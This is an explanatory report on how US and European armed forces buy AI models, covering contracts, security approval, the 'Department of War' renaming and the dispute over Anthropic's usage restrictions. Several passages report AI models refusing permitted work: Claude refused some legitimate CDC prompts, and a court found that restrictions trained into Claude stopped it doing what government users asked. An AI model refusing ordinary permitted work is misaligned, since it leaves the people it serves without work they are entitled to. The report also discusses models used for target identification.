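# Defence procurement of AI, and the ethical and reputational choices of the companies that supply it

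## How armed forces buy AI models

Defence procurement of AI means armed forces and defence ministries buying AI systems. In the 2020s they began to buy general-purpose models, mainly large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. Companies built these for civilian customers, and the same model can draft a letter, translate a message, write code or summarise reports. The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

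A vendor is a company that supplies an AI model or AI service, directly or through another contractor. Vendors usually attach a usage policy, which is a set of written rules on what customers may and may not do with the model. A usage restriction is a ban on a particular use, set by the policy or the contract. Anthropic has insisted on two restrictions in its dealings with the Pentagon. One covers autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action. The other covers mass domestic surveillance, the bulk collection or analysis of information on a country's own residents without individual suspicion. People disagree about whether vendors should insist on such restrictions and whether armies should accept them. A restriction binds only those who have agreed to it, and who has agreed to which restrictions depends on how the army bought the model.

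### What the models are for

Office work is probably the largest use by number of users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial models, had more than 2 million users in one week, as Graham (2026) reported that September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, put the number of heavy users at about half a million. Both figures come from the Pentagon. Officials have boasted of using the portal to produce reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Staff also use the military version of ChatGPT for planning documents, logistics and travel forms. OpenAI described its own Pentagon pilot in similar terms, as a way to give service members easier access to health care, provide a better view of acquisition data and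 support cyber defence.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude until the end of February 2026. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed much of this, since they permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Models also help to choose targets, though there is less public evidence of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". A model that proposes targets for officers to approve falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, although the difference shrinks if the officers approve whatever it proposes.

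### The routes to a model

The simplest route is an ordinary procurement contract. US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a common rulebook with standard terms, and the Pentagon adds its own supplement, the DFARS. The Pentagon began rewriting the DFARS in December 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. The new parts took effect on 1 February 2026 as "class deviations", which let contracting officers use new wording before the formal rulemaking is complete.

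Agencies often don't need to negotiate for commercial software, because the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, runs a catalogue of pre-agreed offers. In August 2025 it added ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). A later agreement with OpenAI, in September 2026, offers discounted prices that depend on how much an agency uses.

The version of a model that an agency gets can affect which prompts the model refuses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then had to find a way to let the agency use the model for legitimate work. The Pentagon has instead used Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security customers, since March 2025.

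The Pentagon often buys prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary contracts and exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that officials tailor the terms of each agreement, whereas ordinary contracts use standard terms. This suits a product as new as a language model and lets a vendor argue for its own conditions. A prototype agreement can also help the vendor win later business. Booz Allen Hamilton, for example, won a contract of up to $96 million for wireless networks on ships without having to compete for it, under an exception for work that follows from a prototype. The Pentagon announced that contract on the same day as its prototype agreement with OpenAI.

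The best-known AI purchases took this form. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", but the agreements went well beyond a sale of software. The Pentagon could share its test data, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI with the companies. The companies were to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own coming models and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

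The parties later amended the agreements, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out during negotiations over use on classified networks. OpenAI signed its amendment on 27 February 2026. The amendment provides for company engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands. The government redacted the whole of its "System Oversight" section.

Such bargaining can extend to the behaviour of the model itself, as one disputed clause shows. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one released version of the OpenAI agreement included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this version was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract,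 then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon has since said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The documents are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this wording, but weak evidence that OpenAI accepted it.

The Pentagon often buys AI models through another company rather than from the developer. A cloud provider offers the model as one of its services, or a prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, builds it into a larger product. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, attributes Claude's wide use in the Pentagon to an arrangement with Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work. Other contractors supply products that contain Claude or that their staff wrote with its help, so a system can contain a model that its buyer never ordered.

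The last route is a department-wide platform. The Pentagon announced GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Gemini. Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, but Claude did not, because of the dispute over Anthropic's two restrictions. A platform changes how the department bargains with suppliers, because the department can put several models behind one login and move its staff between them. An official described this to Vincent as a way to avoid dependence on any one vendor.

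### Ceilings and commitments

The $200 million that press reports commonly give as the value of each 2025 agreement is a ceiling, the most the government could spend under it. The amount the government has legally committed, called the "obligated" amount, can be far smaller. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the daily list of new awards, gives the OpenAI agreement a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation of $1,999,998, or 1 per cent. Small initial obligations are not peculiar to AI. The first item on the same list is an aircraft electronics contract with a ceiling of $2.18 billion, on which the Air Force initially obligated about $8.8 million, or 0.4 per cent.

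The gap closes only if the government exercises its options, which are rights to buy more on terms already agreed. In June 2025 Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted the OpenAI award, whose estimated completion date was only a year away, with big IT contracts that spread their headline value over many years. But by 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI signed the amendment for classified networks, the agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and its total potential value had risen only from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts. Anthropic's agreement also began with $1,999,998, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists no further money as of August 2025.

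| Agreement | Announced ceiling | Obligated | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | March 2026 |
| Anthropic, prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| OpenAI, US Cyber Command | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | October 2025 |

The Cyber Command purchase, an agreement for an AI platform and training listed in HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, drew no headlines but carried more committed money than the famous one. These entries do not measure all that a vendor earns from the military, because each covers a single agreement and payments for the same model may run through a cloud provider, a prime contractor or another office. They do show that the $200 million was not income the companies had already secured.

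### Security authorisation

Even after signing a contract, the government must separately approve the company, the cloud service and the model before the armed forces can use the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes the company's approvals. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon approved Claude at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government's common security review for cloud services, and at the Pentagon's own Impact Levels 4 and 5.

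Impact Levels grade cloud environments by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, and Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have cleared it on GenAI.mil. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was approved. The companies needed new agreements for classified work, which takes place on separate networks.

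Testing also recurs because developers replace a deployed Claude model with a newly trained one instead of patching it like ordinary software. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but it neither performs nor supervises the tests.

In US law, a national security system is a government information system used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating a weapon. Because the definition depends on function, an unclassified system can qualify. If the Secretary of Defense makes a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, the Pentagon can exclude that supplier from them. Secretary Pete Hegseth used this power against Anthropic in March 2026, and the company challenged the decision in court.

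### From developer to analyst

The Pentagon has used Claude through other companies' platforms. R&D World reports that in November 2024 Anthropic joined with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and Palantir to bring Claude into secure government environments. According to the court, the partners whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon agreed to an Anthropic usage policy written for that work, which was looser than the commercial one. The Pentagon also described an indirect arrangement in a memorandum of March 2026, complaining that Anthropic had questioned a use allowed under "their existing contract with our Prime contractor".

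Few of the detailed terms are public, so the other entries in the table are inferred from the ordinary rule that a contract binds only its parties.

| Link | Who has the contract | Whose usage rules bind whom |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Amazon Web Services | Anthropic and the cloud provider | Anthropic's policy binds the cloud provider |
| Amazon Web Services to Palantir | The cloud provider and the prime contractor | The cloud provider's terms, and Anthropic's policy if Palantir accepted it, bind Palantir |
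| Palantir to the Pentagon | The prime contractor and the government | The Pentagon owes Palantir whatever restrictions their contract repeats |
| The Pentagon to the analyst | No contract with any vendor | Orders, law and department rules bind the analyst |

Anthropic's usage policy can therefore bind Palantir without binding the Pentagon. If Palantir left a restriction out of its contract with the Pentagon, the analyst could break it without putting the Pentagon in breach, and Anthropic's complaint would be against Palantir. If Palantir included the restriction, the Pentagon would owe that promise to Palantir. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was directly with the Pentagon. Anthropic could not watch the analyst work under either arrangement. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" because the company could not enforce it technically and had no direct view of how the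 Pentagon used the model.

The government's terms pass through the same chain in the opposite direction. A flow-down clause is a term that a prime contractor must repeat in its subcontracts, so a rule the government sets for Palantir also applies to Palantir's subcontractors. The government's terms can conflict with the vendor's. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose regardless of the vendor's policy. A prime contractor cannot agree to that clause while it is bound by an Anthropic policy that forbids two of those purposes. It has to renegotiate with the Pentagon or Anthropic, or find another model.

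GSA has made the most detailed attempt to write flow-down clauses for AI, but they apply to its own contracts, not to those the Pentagon writes for itself. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the version proposed in June 2026. It sorted the supply chain into developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, and gave each role its own duties. The prime contractor would have to pass these duties on or collect written attestations that the others complied, and report any known breach within 72 hours. The proposal would also limit usage policies, because a model could not refuse a government request on the basis of the contractor's or service provider's own discretionary policies, although nobody would have to retrain it.

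The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that a prime contractor may have no contract with the AI company whose compliance it must ensure. A small firm that reaches a model through a cloud service has little hope of dictating terms to the model's developer. GSA issued the final text of the clause on 1 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency had incorporated some public comments and would use the text ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause was to take effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

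### France and Britain

European ministries use some of the same routes but are more concerned about where the model runs and who owns the company that supplies it. Britain's Ministry of Defence still chose a US supplier when it took the cloud route, announcing a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in September 2025 for uses including data analysis and AI.

France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced in January 2026 that it had awarded a framework agreement to Mistral AI, a French developer. Framework agreements, which are common in European procurement, fix terms in advance for orders the buyer may place later, so, like an American contract ceiling, they commit less money than their scope suggests. This one gives all the French armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, and the ministry's defence AI agency manages it. The ministry also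 required the models to run on French infrastructure. Because the ministry contracts directly with Mistral, it can settle any usage restriction with the company that wrote it, whereas a Pentagon office buying through Palantir has to rely on what Palantir agreed.

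## What renaming the Department of Defense changes for contractors

Companies that sold AI models to the Pentagon in the summer of 2025 signed agreements with the Department of Defense, but now deal with officials who write as the "Department of War". President Donald Trump introduced the second name in Executive Order 14347, signed on 5 September 2025. The order gave the department an extra title for some purposes but did not change its legal name, so it altered no contract. Other orders and rules from the same period do lead to new contract terms, and they are easy to confuse with the renaming because the Pentagon issues many of them under the new name.

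### The order, provision by provision

The full text of Trump's order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), is in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Section 1 gives his reasons, and section 2 contains the rules.

Subsection (a) lets the Secretary of Defense use "Secretary of War" as an "additional secondary title" in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and "non-statutory documents within the executive branch". Subsections (b) and (c) extend this permission to the department, the Secretary's office and lower officials such as the deputy secretary. None of the three mentions contracts. A contract is a non-statutory document, but because a company also signs it, it is hardly "within the executive branch".

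Subsection (d) requires other agencies to accept the new titles, provided that the titles cause no confusion about legal, statutory or international obligations. A contract creates legal obligations, so an official who uses the new title in one must make clear which agency it means.

Subsection (e) matters most to a contractor. Under it, statutory references to the Department of Defense, its Secretary and its officials "shall remain controlling until changed subsequently by the law". Congress set the department's name in Title 10 of the US Code, and a president cannot amend a statute by order. The Secretary of Defense therefore keeps his statutory powers over vendors, including the power to designate a supply chain risk, even when he signs as Secretary of War.

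Subsections (f) and (g) gave the Secretary 30 days to submit a notice for Congress of any office that had begun using the new name, and 60 days to recommend the steps needed to make the name permanent. Congress had received neither by mid-January 2026, according to *The Costs of Using the Name "Department of War"* (2026), a letter from the Congressional Budget Office to two Democratic senators.

Section 3 of the order is standard wording. Officials must carry out the order within existing law and budgets, and nobody gains a right to enforce it in court, so a vendor could not use it to sue an office for choosing the wrong name.

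Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Renames DOD the ‘Department of War,’ But Will it Stick?* compares the new name to a "doing business as" name, under which a company trades without changing its registered name. The comparison works well for contracts, since a company that starts trading under another name still owes its suppliers the same money.

### Why existing contracts carry on

The customer in a Pentagon contract is the United States, acting through the department. Contracting officers sign on behalf of the United States, and a company seeking unpaid money in the Court of Federal Claims sues the United States. Renaming the department does not change either party to the contract, so the company needs no novation, the formal agreement that substitutes one party for another. The Congressional Budget Office similarly reasoned that even a full legal renaming would probably not affect treaties,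 because the United States is the party to them.

Executive orders also have no direct effect on a contractor's obligations, because they instruct officials, who must then change the contract. According to guidance on the site of Chambers, a legal publisher, a contracting officer applying Executive Order 14398, which concerns contractors' diversity programmes, can put the new clause into a new contract, add it when exercising an option, or modify an existing contract. A modification needs the company's agreement unless the contract has a Changes clause that lets the government act alone. Courts sometimes read a missing clause into a contract under the Christian doctrine, named after a company in a 1963 case, but only where regulations already made the clause mandatory. Executive Order 14347 does not prescribe a clause.

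The law firm Latham & Watkins took a similar view of Executive Order 14372, with which Trump tried in January 2026 to stop underperforming defence contractors from paying dividends and buying back shares. No standard contract provision gave the Pentagon that power, so the firm expected the ban to be hard to enforce until officials wrote new provisions, though it noted that they could already withhold payments. Unlike the renaming, that order was aimed at what contractors do. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on the order, *Executive Order on Defense Contracting* (2026), calls the customer the Department of Defense and describes the new name as a "secondary" designation.

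The renaming might also have changed procurement regulations. The Pentagon began rewriting the DFARS three months after Trump signed the renaming order. Wiley's *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* traces the rewrite to two other orders, 14275 and 14265, and to the department's own acquisition strategy. The Department of Defense's list of the new texts, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, gives the same basis.

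The new name does appear in these documents. The memo for one rewritten part, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 33*, refers to the "Secretary of War" and cites orders 14275 and 14265 as its authority. In a deviation of July 2026, the Department of Defense (2026) used both names within a few lines. It cited a court order in a lawsuit by the Chinese company Alibaba against the "U.S. Department of Defense", then a memo by the "Department of War Chief Information Officer" that suspended the move to the next phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. Companies preparing for certification had a practical reason to read that memo under either name.

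The Pentagon can change names in the DFARS through a technical amendment published in the Federal Register, as it did after an earlier reorganisation to replace the outdated names of several offices. There appears to be no comparable amendment or class deviation for the name of the department. Such a change would alter the wording of later contracts but not the duties in them.

### Which documents carry the new name

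The Pentagon adopted the name quickly where the order allowed it. It issued a "Department of War" brand guide on 25 September 2025, and the Air Force told all its units that month to put the new seal on their letterhead.

The most detailed public instructions come from the Pentagon's inspector general, who audits the department and investigates fraud against it. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Guidance for use of Department of War Secondary Titles* (2026) applies only to that office, but its staff had to decide case by case where a secondary title is safe. From 6 April 2026 they put the new name on letterhead, seals, websites, report covers and letters to Congress. They also use it in email signatures, as do contractor employees who name the office in theirs. They add a standard footnote to explain that the secondary title does not affect the office's legal title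 or authority.

The office kept the new name out of subpoenas, court filings, staff credentials and agreements with organisations outside the department. Its staff use the new name in memorandums of understanding within the department only if these are unrelated to a government contract. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates contractor fraud, may not use the new name at all. A vendor under investigation would therefore receive a subpoena under the old name and might receive an audit report under the new one.

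Defense One's *Pentagon investigators blocked from using 'War Department' in official documents* (2026) suggests that the investigators' office feared for its criminal cases. An unnamed contractor told the outlet that even small departures from the statutory name could undermine them. Defense One also reports that the Pentagon has compelled contractors to use the new name, but does not describe how. The order places duties only on government agencies, so any pressure on companies must come from the Pentagon's instructions or from a company's wish to please its customer.

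Law firms seem to have written little about the name itself. On its blog, the company Namauu advises contractors to copy whichever title is on the government's document, quote the solicitation number, and wait for formal guidance before changing any procurement language. The blog is a weak source, but this advice is sensible.

### An agreement signed in July 2025 and modified in 2026

A vendor that signed a prototype agreement with the Department of Defense in July 2025, as Anthropic did, would have nothing new to sign when the Pentagon office managing the agreement changed the name on its letterhead that September. The price and end date would not change, and neither would a usage restriction such as a ban on using the vendor's model in autonomous weapons.

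In March 2026 the office sends a proposed modification headed "Department of War". It would extend the agreement by a year and replace the restriction with the any-lawful-use clause that Hegseth ordered in January. The heading has no legal effect, but the extension and the clause take effect if the vendor signs. If the vendor refuses, the July 2025 terms continue until the agreement expires or the government ends it under whatever termination rights it has.

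The vendor should still check whether its agreement lets the government change terms without the vendor's consent. In an other transaction agreement, this depends on what the parties wrote. In ordinary contracts for commercial products, the standard terms allow changes only by written agreement of both sides. If a vendor refuses a change, the government can apply pressure by withholding further orders or buying from a competitor, as it could under the old name.

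| Part of the arrangement | Effect of the new name | What would change the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, emails, seals, forms | New title and design | These do not set the terms |
| Parties | None: the United States remains the customer | A novation |
| Price and end date | None | A signed modification or an exercised option |
| Usage restriction | None | A new clause that the vendor accepts |
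| DFARS clauses in an ordinary contract | None: they keep the old name | A new rule or class deviation, then a new or modified contract |

OpenAI's agreement followed this pattern, since the provision for company engineers inside military units came from the signed amendment of February 2026.

### The renaming bills in Congress

Only Congress can change the legal name, and Republicans have tried to do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Garcia reported in The Independent that the House Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor, rejected their first attempt in September 2025, within days of the order.

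The next attempt got further. On 4 June 2026 every Republican present on the House Armed Services Committee voted for the renaming and no Democrat did (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The same month, the House Appropriations Committee added it to its separate spending bill and passed that bill 34 to 27 (Breaking Defense, *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt ‘War Department’ renaming*, 2026). The White House backed the policy bill's renaming clause on 21 July, calling it the "final restoration" of the name (Office of Management and Budget, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 2026).

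The House passed the policy bill the next day by 216 votes to 212. The narrow margin is a poor measure of opinion on the name, because Democrats also objected to the bill's spending increases and some of its social policy provisions (Freking, 2026). The Senate had yet to approve its own version (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Both bill texts released on 8 December 2026 omit the renaming, although Republicans in each chamber had voted for it earlier in the year. *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) describes them as rival House and Senate versions, released after the chambers failed to agree on a compromise. *美国“战争部”更名条款，删了* (胡, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua news agency, also reports the omission but describes a compromise text, from which Republicans dropped the renaming after months of talks with Democrats so that the bill could pass by the end of the year.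 The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), authorises money for the "Department of Defense" in its opening lines.

On 9 December it was unclear whether Trump would threaten a veto over the missing clause. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which makes a legal renaming even less likely. The White House can keep using the secondary title, and a later president can drop it, without approval from Congress.

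Existing contracts would probably continue even if Congress passed a renaming, because it has usually provided for references to the old name when renaming part of the government. The National Security Act of 1947 turned the Department of War into the Department of the Army, and provided that laws and orders relating to the old department would be treated as relating to the new one. It also created a separate Air Force and placed the services under a new body, the National Military Establishment. In 1949 Congress renamed that body the Department of Defense and provided for its functions to continue. Today's department was therefore never called the Department of War, the name that Trump's order "restores". That name belonged to what is now one of its parts.

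The 1947 law had to divide the old department's work among successors. A renaming now would be simpler because the same body would keep the same work. The House Armed Services Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, would in one sentence make any reference to the Department of Defense in a US law, regulation, document, record or other paper count as a reference to the Department of War. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that, with continuity language like that used in 1949, the two names would denote one legal entity and contracts would stay valid without immediate modification. A smaller precedent is the General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004. Congress kept its contracts in force by statute, and the agency used up its old letterhead.

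### What the change costs

The widely quoted cost estimate of $10 million to $125 million, from the Congressional Budget Office's letter of 14 January 2026, covers only the secondary title. The Pentagon declined to share its plans, so the office based its estimate on the Army's renaming of nine bases that honoured Confederate officers.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that renaming the department would cost between $9.9 million and $125 million. The lower figure multiplies the 18 directorates in the Secretary's office by about $550,000, the budget office's estimate of the cost of similar changes for each organisation on a renamed Army base. The upper figure starts from an earlier estimate of $62.5 million for removing Confederate names and images across the whole department. The Army's costs for renaming nine bases had risen from $21 million to $39 million, and the same proportional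 rise would bring the $62.5 million to $116 million. The budget office rounded this up to $125 million, so the upper figure is an informed guess based on a different exercise. The best direct evidence is a Pentagon report that five organisations spent $1.9 million on items such as flags, plaques and badges, but it covers only 30 days.

The office estimates that a legal renaming could cost hundreds of millions of dollars if officials replaced everything at once, or little more than the secondary title if they went slowly. The Pentagon estimated that the legal change would cost nearly $52 million and require about 7,600 changes, Stars and Stripes reported. 胡 mistakenly applies the $125 million estimate for the secondary title to the legal renaming. None of these figures covers what contractors spend on their own templates and websites.

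### What the name signals

The administration justifies the new name mainly as a deterrent. The fact sheet that accompanied the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, argues that "Defense" conveys only defensive capabilities, while "War" tells adversaries that the United States is ready to fight. It quotes George Washington's remark that being prepared for war is an effective means of preserving peace. The order also credits the department with victory in the War of 1812 and both world wars under its old name. Trump called "Department of War" a "much more appropriate name", according to Army Times (2026). Fox News' *White House defends 'aptly named' Department of War* reports that the White House stood by the change after the cost estimate came out.

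Critics object to the cost and the message. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee and one of the senators who asked for the estimate, called the renaming a vanity project in the committee's *CBO Tells Merkley*, which also describes the order as unofficial and symbolic. Other opponents think the name makes the United States look belligerent abroad, 胡 reports. Defense One's unnamed contractor complained of friction with Congress, other agencies and foreign partners, all of whom rely on the legal name. Supporters and critics largely agree that foreign governments will notice the name, but disagree about whether it will frighten or alienate them. Neither side has produced much evidence.

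Companies often justify military sales as a contribution to defence. The order renaming the department makes it harder for them to describe their work as purely defensive, because Trump wrote in section 1 that the new name shows a willingness to fight and win wars, "not just to defend", and to wage war "to secure what is ours".

The Department of Defense fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq under that name, and its AI agreements of summer 2025, which predate the renaming order, already aimed to "improve military advantage". Anyone who judged a vendor by what its customer does had the same grounds for approval or objection before September 2025. The new name may still matter to people who see only the headline, because "Department of War" sounds blunter. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, for instance by asking people about the same contract under each name.

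Statements by vendors and their staff suggest that using the name Department of War implies little endorsement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it in the February 2026 statement in which he refused to give up the company's two restrictions. OpenAI used it days later when it announced an agreement with the department, and Google and OpenAI employees used it in an open letter supporting Anthropic's restrictions. These writers disagreed about the terms of supply, and their arguments were about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

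Changes in policy give a vendor more reason to reconsider what it is endorsing. The White House statement that supported the renaming in July 2026 also opposed section 1524 of the same bill, which would have required the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and set measures for factors such as the degree of human involvement. The Office of Management and Budget objected that human involvement is hard to define and measure, and that the requirement would delay systems that save American lives. A vendor that has accepted an any-lawful-use clause relies partly on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy to determine what its model may do in a weapon.

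## The case for supplying every lawful military use

The any-lawful-use clause began as half a sentence in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The memorandum was one of three on AI issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a note for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

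Most of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven projects to lead the change. One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Vendors must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

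The section on "Responsible AI" is a single paragraph, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it Hegseth ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract that buys AI services, and told the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line. He treated a vendor's usage restrictions much like political bias, as a supplier's opinions interfering with military work. He did not mention human control of weapons there, and gave little argument for the clause.

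Officials gave their reasons later, mostly during their dispute with Anthropic. They have had some outside support, including from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He filed the only outside brief for the government when Anthropic's case reached the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic had fifteen, but those briefs were about the government's penalties, so the count is a poor guide to opinion on the clause. Vendors have also lent support by signing agreements with the Pentagon, which in May 2026 announced deals with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Signing shows that a company found the terms acceptable, but not that it thinks other vendors are wrong to refuse them.

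### Who answers for military decisions

Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws and controls the money. If an operation goes badly, voters can remove the people who ordered it, but they cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company and had no say in its usage policy. Hegseth made this argument on 27 February, when he announced his measures against Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

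The argument doesn't depend on trusting the present government. A vendor with different convictions from Anthropic's could forbid a use that most citizens want, and the public would have no more control over that restriction than over Anthropic's. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who negotiated with Anthropic, also sees a double standard. Anthropic worries that the government could buy commercial data on Americans and analyse it with AI, but Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale.

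In his statement of 26 February, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The two sides differ over whether a company makes a military decision when it declines to sell its product for one purpose. If another vendor will sell, the elected government still decides, with some delay and expense. If nobody else can, the restriction works much more like a veto. When Hegseth used that word, Claude was among the few models available for classified work, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026). The word fits less well now that eight companies have agreements.

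The more careful defenders do not claim that a company must sell to the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says a vendor is free to criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system and "reserves control over lawful military uses". Blanche likewise asked for full access to a model only if it is part of the military's sensitive systems. This position is much easier to defend than Hegseth's.

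Democratic control is an awkward argument for this policy, because a cabinet secretary made it by memorandum. Albergotti cites an article in the legal publication Lawfare, which objected that a defence secretary and a chief executive were haggling over terms that Congress should set.

### Objections in the middle of an operation

A commander who builds a plan around a tool has to know that it will work when it is needed. If its maker might withdraw it, the commander must prepare as though it will fail, and loses much of the benefit of having it. On this argument, the possibility of withdrawal causes this loss even if the maker never objects to any use.

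Officials point to the military's use of Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role, and the question alarmed a Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic had implied that it "may pull that software at any time". Anthropic denies expressing any concern. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the government acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use.

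The dependability argument persuaded two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. They found that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the raid had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's answer that the Pentagon needs new versions, that Anthropic shapes each one in training, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United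 States Department of War*.

One fear is that a vendor could switch off or alter a model during an operation. According to the evidence before the California court, Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. A second, reasonable fear is that the next version might refuse more, or that the vendor might leave. An any-lawful-use clause removes only part of this fear, because permission in a contract does not undo a refusal that a model learned in training. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", but they also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

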